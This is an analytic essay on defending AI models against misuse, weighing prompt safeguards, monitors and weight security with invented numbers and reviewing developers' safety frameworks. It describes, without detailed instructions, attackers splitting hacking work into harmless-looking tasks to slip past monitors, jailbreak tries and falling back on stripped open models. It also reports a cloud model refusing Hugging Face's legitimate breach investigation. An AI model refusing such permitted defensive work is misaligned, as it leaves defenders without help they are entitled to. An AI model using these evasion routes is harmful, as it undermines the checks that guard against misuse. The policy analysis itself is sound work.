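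Long tasks also give safeguards more chances to work. Suppose a hacking agent takes 2,000 steps and a monitor has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stopping it at each step. The agent finishes only about 14% of the time. An attacker can improve the odds by splitting the work into tasks that look harmless, as the Chinese espionage group did in 2025, but this takes some of the planning skill that the model was supposed to replace.

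The argument for putting weight-level attacks first is weakest in claiming that organizations able to cause a catastrophe can also steal a model. Aum had more than enough money for what RAND considers a standard state operation, but it didn't have a hundred specialist hackers, legal cover or the power to intercept communications. States have all of these, but a state with a large weapons program has less to gain from the model and more to lose from a mass killing. A wealthy cult or terrorist group is more likely to download an open model than steal one, retrain it cheaply and accept that it is somewhat weaker. Weight-level attacks therefore matter for such groups mostly through open models. Theft matters mainly if the thief passes the weights on or fails to keep them secret.

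Rescorla grants that safeguards on hosted models, which run on the developer's servers, are modestly effective, but he thinks it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users. People can phrase a request in endless ways, and models behave unpredictably, so filters and refusal training will always miss something. Attackers can also use open models with the safeguards removed.

Well-funded attackers will therefore have AI help even if they know little about AI. He thinks safeguards can at most make them pay for their own computers and accept slightly worse results than frontier models would give. He concludes that defenses against chemical and biological weapons will largely have to be physical, such as restricting ingredients, watching for people who try to buy them, and checking orders for synthetic DNA. For hacking, he would prioritize fixing the software in critical systems such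 as hospitals and power grids, along with widely used free software that no large company maintains.

OpenAI reports that in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries per answer instead of two or three. Twelve tries would not stop a patient attacker, which supports Rescorla. But they leave more evidence for account monitoring, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

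A stronger objection is that being "slightly" behind can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, the month of Rescorla's draft, failed every attempt on Zero Energy. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time. If an attacker's open model is only as good as the best closed model of four months earlier, it may never get in where the newest model always would. The same delay doesn't hinder the attacker on a task that older models can already do. Keeping sophisticated users away from the newest models can therefore prevent a good deal of harm for a while, even if Rescorla is right that it can't prevent misuse altogether. His argument also doesn't apply to unsophisticated users, who may give up when a hosted model refuses.

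### Predicting the first attack

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem imagines that a major terrorist attack has already happened and works backward to examine how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote the paper, which makes nine testable predictions and describes two hypothetical scenarios. As Pazzanese (2026) reported in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the paper warns that companies must act now.

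This method has an advantage over arguing about novices and states in general, because predictions about a particular attack must be specific. But a single event will test all nine predictions, and some may well be right or wrong together, so nine correct predictions about one attack would be much weaker evidence than correct predictions about nine attacks. Investigators may also struggle to establish what happened if the attackers used a downloaded model and destroyed the computer.

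Other analysts expect less dramatic attacks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many of the feared uses of AI are still hypothetical and often come from worst-case speculation. It points out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS, which also expects gradual change, puts propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Terrorists' past preferences are a good reason to doubt that most of them will attempt an engineered virus, but not that they will use AI, since chatbots are now cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. Boko Haram's use of chatbots fits this pattern.

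An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism. The Belfer predictions cover only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so a truck bomb built with a chatbot's advice would not test them, even if it became the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Whether developers should give equal attention to conventional attacks depends on how they weigh frequent attacks that kill a few people against one that may never happen but could kill millions.

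### One rare disaster against many small attacks

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds 40 conventional attacks a year and that each kills five people, for a total of 200 deaths. Suppose also that someone attempts a biological attack once every ten years, with a 1% chance of success without AI, and that a success would kill a million people. Even without AI, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year:

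0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If AI raises the chance of success by 42%, as the laboratory trial estimated for a typical task, it adds 420 expected deaths a year. The biological attack then matters about twice as much as all 40 conventional attacks combined, even though it would happen in only one year out of 1,000.

The next table shows what happens if each of the three guesses is wrong by a factor of three.

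| | All three lower | Original guesses | All three higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 10 years | 3 in 10 years |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |
| Deaths if it succeeds | 333,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| Expected deaths added by AI each year | 16 | 420 | 11,340 |

The conventional attacks matter more than 12 times as much as the biological one with the lower guesses, but the biological attack matters more than 50 times as much as they do with the higher guesses. AI's effect is uncertain too. With the original guesses, and the trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 for AI's multiplier, AI might do anything from preventing 260 deaths a year to adding 1,620.

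Experience won't narrow these ranges soon. Conventional attacks are common enough that a few years of records would show whether the figure of 200 deaths is roughly right. But showing with 95% confidence that successful biological attacks happen no more than once in 1,000 years on average would take about 3,000 years without one. The worst cases matter even more than the typical ones. If one successful attack in 100 killed 100 million people instead of one million, the expected toll would nearly double, and no one could learn about that possibility from the other 99 attacks.

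In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that, more fundamentally, analysts can't assign probabilities to many of the possible catastrophes because they haven't imagined them. They criticize judging future risks only from past experience, and propose that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same done for the most severe AI risks.

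Inventing scenarios can uncover a danger that nobody had listed. It can also mislead, because people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Pricing the scenarios would partly correct for this by forcing someone to put a number on each. If two insurers priced the risk of the same biological attack at $10 million and $1 billion a year, a developer would know that the attack's ranking depended on which insurer was right, and could ask what each had assumed about the attackers.

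## Ranking defenses under a limited budget

A developer with a limited budget should rank defenses by the harm that each dollar prevents. This order can be very different from a ranking of attacks by severity, because a severe attack may cost too much to stop, or most of the blocked attackers may succeed by another route.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is choosing between better prompt safeguards and better security for its model's weights. Each year, 500 people try to get the model's help with a mass killing through its ordinary interface, and one attempt in 100,000 leads to a catastrophe. Thieves steal the weights once every 20 years on average, but one theft in 50 leads to a catastrophe.

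| | Prompt safeguards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts or thefts a year | 500 | 0.05 |
| Chance that one leads to a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Catastrophes a year without the defense | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Share the defense stops | 70% | 50% |
| Displacement | 60% | 10% |
| Catastrophes prevented a year | 0.0014 | 0.00045 |
| Cost a year | $20 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophes prevented per $10 million | 0.0007 | 0.00009 |

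For prompt safeguards, the calculation is

500 × (1/100,000) × 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.0014

Per dollar, prompt safeguards prevent nearly eight times as many catastrophes as weight security, even though most of the people they block find another way. A ranking by severity would put weight security first, because a theft of the weights is 2,000 times as dangerous as a single prompt attempt.

This ranking doesn't show whether either defense is worth its price, which depends on how much damage a catastrophe would do. If a catastrophe did $100 billion of damage, the prompt safeguards would prevent an average of $140 million of damage a year for $20 million, while weight security would prevent $45 million for $50 million. At $1 trillion per catastrophe, both would prevent far more damage than they cost.

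The order can also change partway through the budget, because defenses usually stop the easiest attacks first. Suppose each further $20 million spent on prompt safeguards halves the attempts that still get through. The second $20 million then prevents 0.00015 catastrophes per $10 million, still more than weight security does. The third prevents only 0.000075 per $10 million, so the developer should pay for weight security before spending a third $20 million on prompt safeguards.

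### What would reverse the order

Each row of the next table changes one number and leaves the rest alone.

| | In the example | Where the two defenses are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement of prompt attackers | 60% | About 95% |
| Prompt attempts a year | 500 | About 64 |
| Thefts a year | 0.05 | About 0.39 |
| Chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 6 |
| Cost of weight security a year | $50 million | About $6.4 million |

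Displacement of 95% is plausible when a downloaded model is nearly as helpful as the guarded one, as it may be for routine hacking. It is less plausible in biology if the makers of open models filter their training data. Better weight security can't reverse the ranking by itself, because even stopping every theft would only double the value of weight security.

Several small errors can together reverse the ranking, just as one large error can. If there were half as many prompt attempts, twice as many thefts, and twice the danger from each theft, weight security would come out slightly ahead. Nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of two, so a developer shouldn't treat an eightfold lead as decisive.

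An eightfold rise in the danger of theft changes the ranking only if it is a rise relative to the danger of prompting. A more capable model makes both routes more dangerous, and if both became eight times as dangerous, the order would stay the same. Theft overtakes prompting when safeguards keep the model's new abilities from the public but a thief would get all of them. In the extreme case of an unreleased model, weight security and controls on insiders come first.

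### How the two defenses affect each other

In the example, the two defenses are independent, but prompt safeguards actually affect how much a thief gains by stealing the model. Stealing a model that anyone can jailbreak for $100 provides little besides privacy, while stealing one with strong safeguards also provides everything the safeguards blocked. Suppose better safeguards doubled the rate of theft to one every ten years. The extra thefts would cause 0.001 catastrophes a year, offsetting about 70% of those the safeguards prevent, and weight security would become twice as valuable.

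A doubling is probably too pessimistic, because few people who use jailbreaks could steal a model instead, and states have other reasons to steal one. The 60% displacement figure may already include some of the effect, so a developer has to avoid counting it twice. But the interaction is a good reason to recalculate the value of weight security after improving the prompt safeguards.

Theft of the weights makes the safeguards useless against the thief, and against everyone else if the thief publishes them. If the chance of theft is 5% each year and the thief always publishes, the prompt safeguards would lose about 5% of their value on average. Weight security would prevent half of that loss, which makes it about 8% more valuable than the table shows. Protecting the money spent on safeguards is therefore a real but minor benefit of weight security in this example.

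The interaction matters most for attackers who can use either route. If a state can both jailbreak a model and steal it, blocking only one route won't stop it, because it can use the other. A developer that ranked the defenses one at a time would therefore give each no value against such a state and buy neither. Together, if they work independently, they stop it 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5). Against capable attackers, a developer should therefore compare packages of defenses.

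### Four ways to choose

Ranking by expected value, as in the example, works best when many attackers act separately and change their habits slowly. It misleads when developers counted the attempts before introducing the defense. A developer might count 500 attempts this year, spend its whole budget on prompts, and face a different mix of attacks next year because the more capable attackers have moved elsewhere. Developers then have to estimate expected values by forecasting how attackers will respond, and they have little evidence for such forecasts.

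A minimum standard for every route relies less on such forecasts and forces the developer to list the routes. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it in August 2026. A ranking of attacks wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic hadn't noticed that this route was open.

In the example, a minimum standard adds little cost, even though it pays for weight security, which does less per dollar than prompt safeguards. Buying both defenses for $70 million prevents 0.00185 catastrophes a year, the same number as spending $60 million on prompt safeguards alone, because the later purchases of prompt safeguards achieve so little. The extra $10 million gives the developer some protection in case it has underestimated the risk of theft. A minimum standard works badly if it requires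 so much protection against a harmless route that it uses up the budget. It also works badly if it stays fixed, since attackers can learn what it requires and look for what it leaves out.

Guarding against the worst case is harder to justify. Suppose the developer has only $50 million, enough for either defense but not both, and fears that theft may be ten times as dangerous as in the example. If theft is that dangerous, weight security would prevent 0.0031 more catastrophes a year than prompt safeguards. If the original numbers are right, it would prevent 0.00095 fewer. A developer that wants to minimize its largest possible mistake would therefore choose weight security, even if it thought the fear had only a 1% chance of being correct. A developer that wants to maximize expected value would choose it only if that chance were more than about 23%.

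The worst-case rule has no natural stopping point, because somebody can always think of a worse scenario. But it has some merit against attackers who adapt. A skilled attacker looks for the most damaging gap, so a developer who neglects a scenario can make it more likely.

Raising the cost of the cheapest attack route first makes sense if every attacker can use every route and picks the cheapest one. This rule stops working once the cheapest route is an open-weight model good enough for the job, because the developer doesn't control that model. The rule also ignores who uses each route. Jailbreaking a model costs so much less than stealing its weights that a developer following the rule would keep improving its prompt safeguards and never get to securing the weights.

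A reasonable compromise is to spend a modest minimum on every route the developer controls, allocate the rest of the budget by expected value, and recalculate whenever attackers have had time to respond. The developer can then check the estimates against worst cases, particularly for new models whose abilities nobody has fully measured.

### What developers' frameworks require

The leading developers' published frameworks set capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger protection. None of the frameworks includes a calculation of harm prevented per dollar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires protections that cover both use of Anthropic's products and theft of the weights, which in effect sets a minimum standard for each route. The table shows Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations at the three thresholds that concern misuse.

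| What the model can do | Attackers a developer should be able to stop | Weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | Well-funded and well-staffed groups as well | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Everyone, including teams backed by leading states and malicious insiders | Roughly SL4 |

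For the last two thresholds, the required security depends on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by credible safety rules. This is close to the worst-case rule, but it excludes implausible attackers. At the research threshold, a developer should be able to stop insiders, including its own chief executive.

Anthropic does not promise to meet all of this. For novel weapons, it plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons. It will also identify the most worrying paths to such weapons and share them with policymakers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the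 weakest protections would set the pace.

That is a displacement argument applied to whole companies. It may well be correct, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. If Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' models to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve, and its risk report must still acknowledge any significant danger in absolute terms. Anthropic also judges help with novel weapons against a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly measures help for novices in biology and chemistry against the tools of 2021. Fixed baselines like these avoid the drift that affects the jailbreak scales.

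Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that hacking was still the biggest reason for changes in that report, including changes to weight security and defenses against distillation. Anthropic does guard its models against misuse for hacking, as the Fable 5 dispute showed, but it has not published a point at which stronger measures become necessary.

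OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* includes thresholds for hacking. It dates from a time when OpenAI considered its models too weak to pose severe risks in biology or hacking, even without safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or chemistry triggers security controls and, for public release, safeguards against misuse, but the framework did not yet specify what a Critical rating would require.

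OpenAI had to decide that in the summer of 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical for hacking. It stepped up its testing of both safeguards and security controls, according to OpenAI, and later delayed parts of the model's development and release. For the September release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stronger resistance to jailbreaks alongside stricter isolation of internal systems and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

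Google DeepMind's approach also combines the two kinds of defense. Shah and colleagues at the company propose identifying dangerous capabilities first, then protecting them with both safeguards on use and security for the weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks, a model meets Google DeepMind's hacking threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This is the only one of the six companies' thresholds in the report that refers to expected harm, and it makes no assumption about the attacker's skill.

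### The attackers that frameworks leave out

The Forum found that its members' hacking thresholds mostly cover models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and models that can attack without human help. They generally don't address how highly skilled, well-funded groups would use a model. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its highest threshold includes helping a well-resourced expert devise new attacks on hardened targets. The Forum suggests that highly skilled, well-funded groups may gain less from AI at first and may be more mindful of international norms, but acknowledges that they could do the most harm.

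The exclusions for weight security are similar. Anthropic's protections for known weapons leave out the most capable state attackers. In May 2025, the month the protections took effect, Anthropic also widened its explicit exclusion of insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to the list of revisions in Anthropic (2026). OpenAI describes encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and outside testing, but its governance framework doesn't name the kinds of attacker these measures should stop, so an outsider can't tell from it whether OpenAI expects to keep out a criminal group, a spy agency or neither.

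A developer can defend some of these exclusions on grounds of cost. In the invented example, protection against theft was the worse use of money, and stopping the best-funded states would cost far more than $50 million. But cost doesn't excuse failing to measure how much a model helps experts. Testing costs much less than defending against a state, and without it a developer could miss a rise in danger that would make weight security the top priority.

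The Forum also leaves open whether developers should worry more about giving a little help to many novices or a lot of help to one capable group. The two columns of the worked example represent these cases. A threshold based on what one user can do can't resolve this question because it doesn't account for the number of users. The report's survey of defenses excludes jailbreak prevention and secure model access, which keeps the survey manageable but makes it harder to compare the value of those measures with that of the defenses it covers.

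### What safeguards cost honest users

The $20 million in the example covers only what the developer pays. Honest users also lose time when a safeguard blocks them by mistake. Suppose a developer receives ten million honest requests a day and blocks every request it flags, and each mistake costs the user $5 in lost time. The table uses the rates at which Anthropic's newer and older classifiers flagged ordinary traffic.

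| Share of honest requests blocked | Mistakes a year | Cost to users a year | Catastrophes prevented per $10 million, counting users' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.8 million | $9 million | 0.00048 |
| 0.38% | 13.9 million | $69 million | 0.00016 |

Prompt safeguards rank above weight security in both rows, but their lead falls from nearly eightfold to less than twofold at the higher rate. The order would reverse if users lost more than about $136 million a year. Making classifiers more accurate can therefore raise a defense's value as much as making them harder to fool. Weight security costs customers almost nothing by comparison, though it slows the developer's own researchers.

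Some losses are also much larger than the $5 average. David Bianco of the security firm Cisco Talos calls the effect on defenders a "safety penalty," because they need help with the same malware and exploits that attackers do. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its main cloud AI model to help investigate, and the model refused. According to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Most companies don't have the expertise to switch so quickly. Bianco adds that when AI companies banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved to models on their own machines.

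If Bianco is right, displacement is easier for some attackers than for the defenders they target, and a safeguard could do more harm than good during an attack. One incident can't show how often this happens, and Cisco sells security products. Bianco also argues that open models have closed most of the gap with guarded ones. That may be true for analyzing malware, but the Zero Energy results make it doubtful for the hardest tasks. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. If teams shared those refusal rates, developers would have a better estimate of how much safeguards hinder defenders than any they have published.

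OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, especially long tasks the model carries out as an agent. A ChatGPT user may be able to review an action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software stops.

Monitoring also uses computing power that could have served customers. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That system watches for misbehavior by the models themselves, so the figure doesn't measure the overhead of preventing misuse, but it shows how much computing power close monitoring can use.

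### Verified access for trusted users

Developers can make safeguards less of a burden on defenders by verifying who they are and giving them fewer restrictions. This is a form of differential access, which means deciding who gets which abilities so that defenders benefit before attackers do. A developer may simply encourage defenders to use a weak model, but may limit a very dangerous one to a few organizations. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, then planned to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

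The reason to do this quickly is that defenders' advantage won't last. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window," a short period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities are widely available. OpenAI profits when defenders buy its models, but the argument holds regardless, because a flaw that a defender fixes now stays fixed when open models gain those abilities.

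Verified access also creates a new attack route. The Forum warns that people can fake credentials or change employers, that insiders at trusted organizations can misuse their access, and that checking applicants by hand is slow. Suppose a developer exempts 5,000 organizations from its safeguards, criminals or insiders misuse the access of one in 1,000 each year, and each misuse has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. The program would then cause 0.0005 catastrophes a year, more than a third of what the prompt safeguards in the example prevent. With 500 organizations, it would cause a tenth as many. The developer can also reduce this risk by exempting each organization only for the work it does, so a malware analysis team gets no extra help with biology.

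Keeping the program small can exclude organizations that may need the help most, such as a small hospital or water company. The Forum notes that smaller organizations may lack the staff to pass a demanding check. One solution is to give access first to those whose work protects many others, such as the makers of widely used software. A hospital that installs their fixes benefits from the model without having to qualify for it.
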